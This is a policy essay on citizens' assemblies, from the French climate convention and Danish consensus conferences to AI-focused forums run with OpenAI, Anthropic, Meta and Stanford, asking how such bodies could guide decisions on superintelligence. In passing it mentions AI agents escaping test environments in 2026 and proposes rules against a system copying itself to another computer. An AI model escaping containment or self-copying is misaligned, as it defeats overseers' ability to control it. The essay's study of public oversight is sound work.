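Most of the disagreement is about the modified proposals. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law ended them only where the train takes less than two and a half. Someone could call that a success because France banned some flights, or a failure because the weaker rule spared most of the routes members wanted to cover. A fair summary is that about a fifth of the proposals survived intact and about half survived in some altered form.

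When members of the French climate convention met again in February 2021, they gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) describes the case as a warning about states making promises they can't keep.

The public had doubts about the members too. In a survey in October and November 2020, 74% of those who had heard of the convention doubted it was representative, and only 28% of all respondents trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues. Yet 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens that could veto laws.

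The members had decided against putting their technical measures to a referendum. One common argument was that other voters would be less "enlightened" than the members had become. The critic makes a similar argument against assemblies, which is that their members understand less than experts do.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark's experiments began much earlier and with far fewer people. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Later conferences covered food irradiation, human genome mapping and genetically modified food.

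The Board settled on a panel of about 15 lay people, chosen from those who answered an advertisement or invitation. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject, writing questions and helping to choose experts. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then wrote a report, often working late into the night. On the last morning, the experts could correct factual errors in the report but couldn't change the panel's opinions.

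Parliament did not have to follow these reports, but it sometimes acted in line with them. After the 1987 conference, it decided that the national biotechnology programme would not fund research on genetically engineering animals. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it allowed the technique only for dried spices.

Critics point out that 15 volunteers can't represent a country. It's also hard to show that the panels changed parliament's position, because parliament was already cautious and had passed a law regulating gene technology in 1986. In 2011 the Danish government decided to end the Board's public funding, and the Board became an independent foundation.

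### Did the members judge well?

We can judge an assembly's competence by asking whether its members got facts wrong, what independent experts made of their conclusions and whether those conclusions follow from what the members heard. These questions are more useful than whether the reader agrees with the result, which isn't evidence about competence. Someone who dislikes nuclear power may admire the South Australian jury and think the Korean panel was misled, while someone who likes it may think the opposite.

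Factual errors by assembly members are hard to count. In Denmark, experts corrected the panel's mistakes before the final report came out, and in France, lawyers and advisers reworked the members' drafts for months. The Korean panel published its answers without any reasoning to check. A report without errors therefore shows only that lay people can produce one with experts' help. That may be enough, since an assembly on AGI would also have experts. But organisers who want to know how much the members understood should publish the drafts from before the corrections.

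The South Australian jury did well on the economics. A committee of the state parliament had also wanted an independent opinion of the Jacobs business case, and it agreed without dissent to commission one, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2017). It hired a Washington firm, and Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016) came out on 11 November, five days after the jury's verdict. The consultants thought the project could be profitable on some assumptions, but they questioned several important ones, including the price that foreign customers would pay. The jurors, who were not economists, had already found much the same weakness in the business case.

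The jurors' doubts about the forecast alone support only "not yet", rather than ruling out the plan under any circumstances. One reasonable response to an unreliable forecast is to ask for a better one. But according to a letter quoted in the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2016), Jacobs's project manager, who had also spoken to the jury, told the parliamentary committee that firming up the business case would take six years and cost A$300–600 million. Jurors could sensibly decide that the answer wasn't worth that much. They could also reject the plan because Aboriginal people didn't consent to it, which no economic study would change.

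The Korean panel's two answers, to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power, are compatible, because a country can complete two reactors it has already started and then build no more. Members may have wanted to finish because 1.6 trillion won had already been spent. That would be a mistake, known as the sunk cost fallacy, because the money was gone whatever they decided. A good reason to continue was that the work already done made the reactors cheaper to finish. The vote doesn't show which reason persuaded people.

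The French convention has the most serious failure of the four, because nobody checked whether its proposals would achieve the goal. The prime minister had asked for an emissions cut of at least 40%. Members voted with only a rough rating, from low to high, of each block of measures, which they had received a few days earlier, and no estimate of the combined effect. A later official study found that the government's bill would deliver between half and two-thirds of the target, but the bill was a weakened version of the convention's package, so the figure doesn't show whether the original would have succeeded. A few days after the vote, Berghmans, Rüdinger and Saujot wrote in *La Convention citoyenne sur le climat* (2020) that the convention showed citizens could master technical complexity. Berghmans had watched the convention as one of the researchers, and members clearly learned a great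 deal, but mastering the subject should include knowing whether the proposals would meet the target.

The advisers were at least as much to blame, since adding up emissions was their job, though Giraudet and colleagues suggest they lacked the resources for it. An assembly on AGI could easily repeat the mistake. Its members might set a limit on the risk of catastrophe, then approve forty sensible rules about testing, security and reporting without anyone estimating whether the rules kept the risk below the limit. The organisers should pay for that estimate before the vote, even if it's very rough, and let members change the package after seeing it.

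### How far do these cases carry over to AGI?

The Korean panel decided whether the country wanted the reactors. It didn't have to decide whether they were safe enough to build, because the country's nuclear regulator had approved their construction in June 2016. That regulator can also draw on its earlier reviews. When it approved two later reactors, it relied on its safety reviews of previous ones and concentrated on the differences in design, according to Asia Economy's *'Symbol of Nuclear Ecosystem Restoration' Shin Hanul Units 3 and 4*.

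AI testers can compare a new model with the previous one too, but the main worry about superintelligence is that it will do things no earlier system could. Superintelligence also has no established regulator, so an assembly deciding whether to permit it would have to consider the safety question that the Korean panel could leave to others.

The French members had a shared starting point on climate change. In the first session they heard from Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who helped to lead the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, and many said publicly that her talk had radically changed their attitude. She was summarising decades of measurements that nearly all specialists accept, and nobody could give an equivalent talk on superintelligence. An equally persuasive opening talk by one AI researcher would convert the members to one side of an unresolved dispute, as Soares did with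 some of his audience at Harvard. The French members also had a target in tonnes of greenhouse gas, so anyone with the right data can check whether it has been met. Specialists still disagree about how to measure progress towards AGI, let alone the danger from it.

Gene technology in 1987 is the closest match to AGI. It was young, its worst dangers were hypothetical and scientists disagreed about how to regulate it. But biologists had been moving genes between organisms in laboratories for more than a decade, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence to study. The Danish panels also left the least evidence about how well their members reasoned, which makes this case one of the hardest to learn from.

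The skill that the South Australian jurors showed probably carries over to AGI. They noticed that a very large forecast depended on a price nobody had ever paid, and they didn't need to understand radioactive decay to see it. AI companies and governments make similar forecasts about the wealth that AGI will bring, and campaigners make forecasts about disaster. An assembly could ask what assumptions each forecast depends on and how much it would change if one of them were wrong. It couldn't use this method to find a danger that no witness had thought of.

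A mistake by one of these assemblies would also matter less than a mistake about superintelligence. A later South Australian government could revive the waste plan. If the Korean panel had wrongly cancelled the two reactors, the country would have lost a lot of money but could have built others. (A badly run reactor can do lasting harm, but Korea's regulator would still have had to license these two before they started.) A good record on decisions like these is weak evidence that an assembly should have the final word on a decision nobody could undo.

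Famous cases can also mislead readers about how often assemblies succeed. Of the more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums that Chwalisz and colleagues count, researchers write most about those that were large, expensive or unusually influential. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 had done well, and that half of these successes but only 5% of the 900 failures became well known. A reader of case studies would then find 50 successes and 45 failures, and would think that assemblies succeed about half the time when the true rate was one in ten. The bias could run the other way if scandals attract more attention than assemblies that go well. These four cases show that lay people can sometimes handle a technical question well and what can go wrong, but they can't show how often either happens.

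## What have assemblies on AI concluded so far?

Universities, governments and AI companies have also asked lay people to deliberate about AI itself. Most of these exercises concerned systems that already existed or were about to go on sale, such as chatbots, face recognition and hiring algorithms. No mini-public appears to have directly considered whether anyone should build superintelligence.

| Exercise | When | People | Subject |
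|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI | June 2023 | 1,000 in the US | Risks of large language models |
| Collective Intelligence Project with Anthropic | 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | 2023 | 40 | AI that uses personal data |
| Meta's second forum | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat users |
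| UK People's Panel on AI | November 2023 | 11 | The issues around an AI safety summit |
| Belgian citizens' panel | Early 2024 | 60 | AI in the European Union |
| Meta's third forum | October 2024 | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should treat users |
| Stanford poll on Colorado's AI law | October 2025 | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | Algorithms that make decisions about people |
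| Swiss citizens' assembly | November 2025 | 40 | AI in general |
| Stanford forum on AI agents | November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | How companies should build and use agents |

### The Swiss assembly

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over, asking them to complete an online survey about AI and say whether they could attend for four days. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing. That is about one in 40 of those invited, compared with one in nine for the German food assembly. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little about AI. An assembly on AGI would probably have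 the same trouble, even though its conclusions would also affect the people who were discouraged from attending.

A weighted lottery then chose 40 members, correcting as far as possible for age, sex, education and political leaning. People with a university-level education made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the members. The lottery didn't correct for attitudes to AI, although the survey had included questions about them.

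The assembly members met over two weekends. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the federal parliament discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day, the assembly members questioned Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology association. By the end of the first weekend, the assembly had identified eight groups of issues. On the second weekend, the members reduced these to five, split into working groups to draft proposals, and settled the final wording together.

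They produced 20 proposals, some addressed to politicians and some to society at large. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI ethics, and a task force against cybercrime. They also proposed a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to keep AI from using their work. Several proposals had less to do with technology. One was to give more money to sports clubs, scouts, theatres and similar groups, so that people keep meeting in person.

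The members' strongest statement about advanced AI is in the report's preamble, not in its 20 proposals. The preamble, based on remarks they made at the end, describes AI as a "good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously. None of the proposals specifies how to limit them.

It is odd that loss of control wasn't one of the assembly's five issues, because the public was worried about it. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, they gave 21% of their choices to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, almost as many as to ethics and transparency, which came second. The members may have found loss of control less pressing than jobs or fraud. But they may also have had little to base a proposal on,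 because the talks, as the report describes them, dealt with how AI works, what it consumes and who regulates it.

Choosing EPFL as host also created a conflict of interest. EPFL helped pay for the assembly and supplied its main speaker, and the members then asked the government for long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL first among the examples. They may have been right, since a technical university is an obvious place to spend research money. In an exit survey, they rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can rate a speaker as neutral without knowing what he left out. An assembly on AGI would look more credible if its host had nothing to gain from its advice.

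### Assemblies in the United States, Britain and Belgium

The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI met by video for eight days, twice as long as the Swiss one. Its 40 members came from 21 states and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They considered systems built on people's search history, health records, faces and administrative records. Zhang (2024), who led the project, describes the results in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. Most members wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

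They also agreed that a system that violates someone's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". For example, a program might refuse a reliable borrower based on accurate data showing that people in their district repay fewer loans. Drawing this thoughtful distinction took no knowledge of programming. Nearly all the members said they ended up knowing enough to tell someone what AI is and does.

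The UK People's Panel on AI came closer to the subject of dangerous AI. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss risks from the most advanced models, and the campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the public to talks and debates held around the summit. The panel's recommendations included a global body to govern AI, with citizens involved. Its members later worked with Public Voices in AI, a research programme on public attitudes, according to the British research website UKAIRS. But 11 people can't represent a country, and they were reacting to other people's events instead of working through one question.

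Belgium's panel was larger and had an official sponsor. While the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss AI's place in the EU. But negotiators had already agreed on the EU's main AI law in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape it.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford, describes the lab's October 2025 Deliberative Poll on Colorado's AI Act, which was still in dispute. The act covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a home or medical care, but not the generative AI behind chatbots. Participants discussed consumers' rights and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop these systems and those that use them. The lab compared the national participants with a control group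 of 273 people and the Colorado participants with one of 67. The Colorado group had only 52 participants, so chance alone can easily put its results 14 percentage points away from opinion in the state.

The poll's participants had no formal part in rewriting Colorado's AI law. The Trump administration had criticised the law, and a federal lawsuit led to a pause in enforcement. A policy working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a replacement, as TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports. That text became the basis of a narrower law in 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

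Governments have also invited comments on AI from anyone who wants to send them, which avoids the expense of a lottery and weeks of meetings. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States did this, and concludes that policymakers in all three weren't listening or responding to the comments.

### What did AI companies ask, and what did they change?

Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech driven deliberative projects* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, ran one with OpenAI. It recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census on age, gender, income and region, and asked what they considered most important for making AI safe for the public. Participants chose between two possible answers at a time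 and could add their own.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives results for 136 statements, 92 written by the organization's staff and 44 by participants. Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements. The first was a wish that people should understand AI fully and not rely too much on something they don't understand, and the second was a wish for "sufficient regulations". The lowest-ranked statement was a wish to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild".

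When the staff sorted the statements into 15 categories, the top three (oversight, understanding and governance) were about how to manage risks. Misuse, in fourth place, was the highest category about a particular kind of harm. Statements about advanced AI, including AI taking over, came sixth. The organisers had expected to learn which dangers to test for, but participants cared more about who would be in charge of dealing with them.

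The organisers also removed some statements before anyone could vote on them. Most were duplicates, nonsense or abuse, but staff also removed statements that they "could not action on", giving the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." They understandably wanted results OpenAI could use, but OpenAI could have acted on this statement by not training its next model, though it presumably didn't want to. Because the organisers excluded this option, the exercise can't show how popular stopping would have been.

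OpenAI kept its promise to take part in a discussion with participants and to consider and respond to the results. Six participants met its staff. One worried that AI would come to make every decision better than people do, adding, "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot." In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and listed work it was already doing, such as funding ten teams to experiment with public input. It promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but didn't name anything it would do differently.

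The exercise with Anthropic had a more visible effect. Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and correct its own answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles of their own. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, and put more stress on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small research model on each list. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic kept its own list for the product it sold, but added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

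A member of the public could point to a sentence in a real product's rules that people like her had put there. The change was small, and Anthropic gave up very little by making it.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) counts both exercises as deliberative mini-publics. This seems generous, because most participants only clicked on statements at home. They heard no opposing witnesses and, apart from the six who met OpenAI, had no discussion.

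Meta's forums involved much more deliberation. The company hired Stanford's lab to run Deliberative Polls with control groups. In the second forum, people in four countries met by video in 166 small groups and questioned panels of competing experts, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university's research centre on democracy. Participants considered whether chatbots should seem human, remember past conversations and let users have romantic relationships with them.

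The third forum covered 19 proposals about AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted agents to be open about what they do, and to let users actively choose what an agent remembers rather than have memory on by default. They disliked agents completing tasks on their own in ways users couldn't see. They found using an agent to help with a relationship more acceptable when the other person knew. Stanford's summary calls the forum a model for how the public can shape AI, but doesn't mention any changes Meta made as a result.

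Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Stanford's forum on agents in November 2025, adding five companies to the effort. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants accepted agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Cohere's chief AI officer responded that the findings underscored the importance of things the company already focused on. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of whether a company would defer to the public when asked to do something it doesn't want to do.

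### Does learning about AI make people like it more?

In several of these exercises, people finished with a better opinion of AI than they started with. Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, where Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues ran a Deliberative Poll with a control group. They asked whether public bodies should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, how to get unemployed people into work and which prisoners to release on parole. A mistake in any of these decisions could badly hurt someone, but participants became more supportive overall after learning about the uses in detail, as Stanford CDDRL reports.

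Swiss members also said they viewed AI more favourably by the end, though there was no control group. In Meta's second forum, positive views increased, especially among people who hadn't known much about AI. In the third, participants in several countries saw more benefits in AI after deliberating, and more of them had used it. In Turkey, for instance, that share rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

Participants didn't necessarily accept whatever they heard. In the third forum, they became less likely to agree that AI would make people feel less lonely, and more likely to agree that it helps people to be creative. They had trouble with the more technical facts, such as why chatbots sometimes make things up.

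The pattern suggests that lay people don't panic about AI once they study it, but it doesn't show that they would also warm to superintelligence. Participants in Norway could compare an algorithm with the officials who already make mistakes about parole, but a superintelligence has no such point of comparison. At the Harvard event on extinction risk, an hour with Nate Soares raised the audience's average estimate of the danger. As in the British crime poll, the choice of facts probably matters. A briefing on AI in medical diagnosis will tend to reassure people, and one on AI systems escaping from their test environments will tend to alarm them.

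The funder of an exercise may also prefer one of these briefings. Meta's business benefits when more people use AI, so a company forum that ends this way needs outsiders to check its materials. In the forum on agents, academics and non-profits vetted the briefing for balance.

### What do the conclusions have in common?

Participants repeatedly asked that people stay in control of AI. Swiss members wanted limits on autonomous decisions, the agent forums wanted users to approve important actions, and oversight ranked first in the OpenAI exercise. Participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with AI and what it was doing. When the question allowed it, they wanted public bodies rather than the companies to set and enforce the rules. Many asked for better public education about AI.

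There are two reasons to be cautious about this agreement. First, the exercises have organisers in common. Stanford's lab ran four of the ten in the table, and Fishkin also worked on the Norwegian poll. The Collective Intelligence Project ran two and helped to vet the briefing for one of Stanford's. If these organisers share assumptions about which issues matter, their participants will keep discussing the same things. Second, the demands are easy to support in general terms. Hardly anyone opposes transparency until it becomes inconvenient, such as when an agent repeatedly stops to ask permission while booking a holiday.

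The conclusions differ mostly because the groups were asked different questions. Swiss members could raise any topic, so they could ask for money for the scouts, while Meta's participants could only choose among proposals about how an AI agent should behave. The differences don't necessarily mean that one group was more worried about AI than the other.

The question put to a citizens' jury can narrow its answers. A jury in Brussels discussed whether and how an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) found that the method helped residents contribute their own experience, but also narrowed how they could define the problem and discouraged other ways of thinking about it. Suppose a resident thinks the city should spend its money on preventing shortages. Her view is sensible, but it's hard to fit into a discussion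 of how an algorithm should share out electricity.

### Could anyone carry out the recommendations?

Some recommendations are clear enough for an engineer or a minister to act on, but others leave most of the decision to whoever receives them.

| Recommendation | Where it came from | What someone would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before completing a high-risk action | Forum on AI agents | Which actions count as high-risk |
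| Create a federal office for AI | Swiss assembly | Its budget and legal powers |
| Let agencies and courts decide who is accountable for harm | US Public Assembly | How careful a developer has to be |
| Tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses | Swiss assembly | The rate, and how to prove that AI caused a loss |
| Limit AI's autonomous decision-making | Swiss preamble | Which decisions, since a spam filter also decides things by itself |
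| Have "sufficient regulations" | OpenAI exercise | Nearly everything |

The proposed tax on job losses shows how much work a recommendation can still need. If a bank starts using AI, closes thirty branches and cuts 500 jobs in the same year, someone has to determine how many of those jobs AI replaced. The members also aimed the tax at AI providers, although the bank chose to cut the jobs. A few more days with an economist might have exposed these problems. The French climate convention had lawyers and technical advisers for months, and even its detailed texts changed a great deal on the way through parliament.

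Most of the specific recommendations came from narrow questions. If an organiser asks about a product's settings, a company could put the answer into effect next month, but members can't say that they don't want the product. An open question lets them say so, but they need more time to turn a general wish into a rule.

Politicians can still learn what people care about from a vague recommendation. But a general demand for human control of AGI would only repeat what AI leaders already say, so each company could claim to comply without changing anything. Members would need to make specific demands, for example that a system may not copy itself to another computer, or that a person must be able to stop it within a minute.

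### Has anyone asked a mini-public about superintelligence?

Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports an ordinary poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it's safe and controllable. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, summed up the results by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes beyond the published figures, because although only 5% supported the current unregulated development, someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

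In September 2026, 68% of American voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill combined a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence, so the figure doesn't show how many voters would support either measure alone.

The nearest thing to a deliberation on stopping AI is a conversation in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*. One speaker wanted a way to prevent disaster before AI becomes AGI or superintelligence. Another objected that even the most knowledgeable people who propose stopping can't suggest a feasible way to do it. This difficulty is real, but the speakers chose to take part, so their views are not evidence of what a randomly selected group would conclude.

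Landemore and Tang have proposed a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, but no assembly has yet reached conclusions on that question. This may be because organisers want a sponsor who will listen, and AI companies and technical universities are more willing to hear about chatbot settings than about whether to stop development. Until recently, many people would also have thought the question too remote to spend several weekends on.

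The existing exercises do show that ordinary people can discuss AI for days, disagree politely and reach conclusions that others can understand. They also show a persistent wish for human control. But that wish can support opposite answers about superintelligence, depending on a second premise:

1. People must stay in control of AI.
2. Nobody knows how to stay in control of a superintelligence.
3. Therefore nobody should build one yet.

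Someone who accepts the first premise but thinks engineers can solve the control problem in time may let companies continue. Specialists dispute the second premise, and none of these exercises asked members to hear both sides and judge it. The results also don't show how members would weigh the danger against faster cures for disease, or whether they would still want companies to stop if they thought China wouldn't.

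The evidence is also getting old. The people in the OpenAI exercise gave their views in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out. The members who met in November 2025 couldn't have known that in 2026 AI agents would escape from test environments and, by Landemore and Tang's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies would ask Washington to back an international slowdown. Members who heard about these events might be more cautious. They might also be more hopeful if they heard that AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

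Organisers could fill this gap by giving two separately drawn panels the same witnesses but different questions. The first panel would decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the second would decide what conditions a company must meet before building it. If the first voted for a ban and the second set conditions that no company could currently meet, the two would largely agree. If the second instead set easy conditions, at least one panel's answer would have depended heavily on the question it was given. An organiser who could afford only one panel could adapt the question put to the South Australian jury on nuclear waste and ask under what circumstances, "if any", companies may build superintelligence.

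## What could make an assembly's guidance binding?

None of these exercises on AI gave lay people the power to make a company or a government do anything. Ordinary calls for public comment carry even less weight. *Lost in Translation* counts 510 submissions to Australia's consultation on AI, 326 to the American one and 73 to Colombia's, and no government had to answer any of them.

To judge how binding an arrangement is, it helps to ask who can overrule the assembly and what doing so would cost them.

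| Degree of force | Who can overrule the assembly | What it costs them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whoever receives it | Perhaps some bad publicity | German food assembly |
| Duty to reply | The government or parliament | Giving reasons in public | East Belgium |
| Guaranteed vote | A majority of elected members | Voting no on the record | Paris |
| Automatic referendum | The voters | A public campaign and a vote | British Columbia |
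| Official's prior promise | The official, or a successor | A broken promise | Gdańsk |
| Direct legal effect | Courts, or whoever can change the underlying law | A lawsuit, a new law or a constitutional amendment | Michigan's districting commission |

The rows aren't in strict order of strength. A president who keeps a promise to follow an assembly's recommendation, as South Korea's did over two nuclear reactors, gives the assembly more influence than a law that only requires a reply.

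### A duty to reply

East Belgium, Belgium's German-speaking region, has about 77,000 people and its own parliament. In February 2019 that parliament unanimously passed a decree setting up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped design the system, describe it in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2022).

A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, serves for 18 months. It chooses the subjects for up to three assemblies a year and writes their questions, so politicians can suggest a subject but can't impose one. Each assembly has 25 to 50 members, who aim for consensus and otherwise need a four-fifths majority. A parliamentary committee must then discuss the recommendations with the members in public. The committee and the minister must state whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons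 for any refusal. The committee meets the members again to discuss this reply, and once more a year later to report on progress.

The decree makes only the meetings and the reasons compulsory. Carnegie UK (2026) describes the council as the region's third fundamental democratic institution, alongside parliament and the executive, but the council can't force either of them to adopt anything.

The experts had proposed something stronger, which the final text left out. According to Vivant Ostbelgien (2019), a party that wanted firmer guarantees, a recommendation with 80% support would have gained a special status. Members would have worked with parliament's lawyers to turn it into a decree, and parliament's leadership would have voted on the result.

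Even the weaker version seems to have had some effect. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, published by a German organisation that promotes such assemblies, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. The first assembly, on care, made 14 recommendations, seven of which had an effect. One led to scholarships for student nurses, who must repay the money if they go to work elsewhere. The committees were still answering recommendations in March 2026, when they discussed those of the seventh assembly, on ageing (Parliament of the German-speaking Community, 2026).

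When Ireland's parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly in July 2016, the assembly's *Terms of Reference* also required the government to respond in parliament to each recommendation and, if it accepted one, to say when it expected to hold any referendum. But these terms were in a parliamentary resolution, not a statute, and they set no deadline for the response. The assembly reported on ageing in December 2017. Seven months later the government still hadn't reacted, according to *What happens after a citizens assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018) by David Farrell, the political scientist who led research on the assembly. Fixed dates for public meetings, as in East Belgium, would have made it harder for the government to stay silent.

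### Letting the voters decide

Ireland's constitution had prohibited nearly all abortions since 1983, and only a referendum could change it. The assembly's 99 members spent five weekends on the subject and recommended liberalising the law. Under the 2016 resolution, their report went to a committee of both houses of parliament. The committee agreed to remove the ban (Houses of the Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*, 2017), but rejected the assembly's proposals to allow abortion for social and economic reasons and in cases of serious but non-fatal abnormality (TheJournal.ie). On 25 May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6% (Council of Europe).

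The referendum had full legal force, but no earlier step did. The committee could have rejected the whole report, and the government could have declined to hold a vote. Irish governments have turned down other recommendations, such as the call for stronger economic and social rights from an earlier body, the Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014. Farrell acknowledges some cherry-picking but also sees significant follow-through. A reader commenting on his article suspected that the assemblies had only given politicians cover for referendums that parts of the governing coalition already wanted, and one successful referendum isn't enough evidence to rule that out.

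British Columbia gave its assembly on electoral reform more legal power. Under a 2004 bill (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2004), a recommendation to change the voting system would automatically go to a referendum at the May 2005 election. The bill became law in May 2004, five months before the assembly made its choice, and the government let the members write the referendum question, as the University of British Columbia notes. Politicians could avoid the vote only by repealing the law.

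The result of British Columbia's 2005 referendum on electoral reform would bind the government only if at least 60% of voters supported the proposal and it won a majority in at least 48 of the 79 electoral districts. It won in 77 districts, but only 57.69% of voters supported it (Elections BC, *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform*, 2005). The government could still have acted on that clear majority, but it held a second referendum in 2009, and support dropped to 39.1% (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, *2005, 2009, 2018 electoral referenda*).

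Even a binding yes would only have required the government to introduce a bill, which legislators could have voted down. The British Parliament closed this gap before its own referendum on the voting system in 2011. It wrote the new rules into law first and required a minister to bring them into force if voters said yes. (They said no.)

### Promising to obey

In Gdańsk, Poland, an assembly's conclusions have force because the city has promised to act on them. The City of Gdańsk's *Panel obywatelski* describes a 2017 panel of 56 voting members on civic activity and equal treatment. The city treats a recommendation as binding if 80% of the panel supports it, so 45 members must agree and any 12 can block it. *Panel obywatelski* attributes this binding status to an "informal declaration" by the mayor and council. The mayor's order setting up the panel, in the City of Gdańsk's *Regulamin konsultacji*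 (2017), classifies it as a form of consultation.

Under city law, the mayor must consider holding a panel if 1,000 residents sign a petition, and must convene it if 5,000 sign. Residents can therefore legally force the mayor to ask for a panel's advice, but they can't force the mayor to follow it. This account comes from *Embedding Deliberative Democracy in Poland* (Carson and Gerwin, 2018), and Gerwin was the driving force behind the panels.

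The city seems to have kept its promise. *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies* reports that the city implemented about 75% of the recommendations from its first panels, and that most of the rest were too vague to assess. But at least 11% of the recommendations were implemented for other reasons, such as national law, and the city had planned or even carried out some of them before the panels met. One person involved called the process "a little bit manipulative". Nobody inside or outside the city government was interested in monitoring what happened afterwards.

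A promise to follow an assembly's recommendations is better tested by one that officials dislike than by one they already wanted. President Moon passed that test when he let construction of the two Korean reactors resume, but President Macron failed it when his government weakened many of the French climate convention's proposals.

### Making the law

The Paris Citizens' Assembly, which the city council created in 2021, has about 100 members drawn by lot. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a permanent institution whose members draft measures together with legislators. In July 2024 the council passed the assembly's first "citizen bill", on homelessness, making it city policy. The elected councillors could have voted against it, but a finished bill is harder to set aside than a report of general recommendations.

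Michigan shows that people chosen by lot can make law without anyone else's approval. In 2018 its voters amended the state constitution to let a commission of 13 citizens draw the state's electoral districts. Officials pick the members at random from applicants: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who belong to neither party. Legislators and the governor can't reject the maps, but courts can. In December 2023 federal judges threw out 13 districts in and around Detroit because the commission had relied too heavily on race, and it had to redraw them. The commission needed a constitutional amendment to get its power, and it is much smaller than a citizens' assembly and has a much narrower job than governing AGI.

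Belgium's constitution ruled out anything similar in East Belgium. Clarenne's legal analysis, *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2023), explains that under Article 33, public bodies may exercise power only in the ways the constitution lays down. Lawyers also read Article 42 as forbidding anyone to instruct members of parliament on how to vote.

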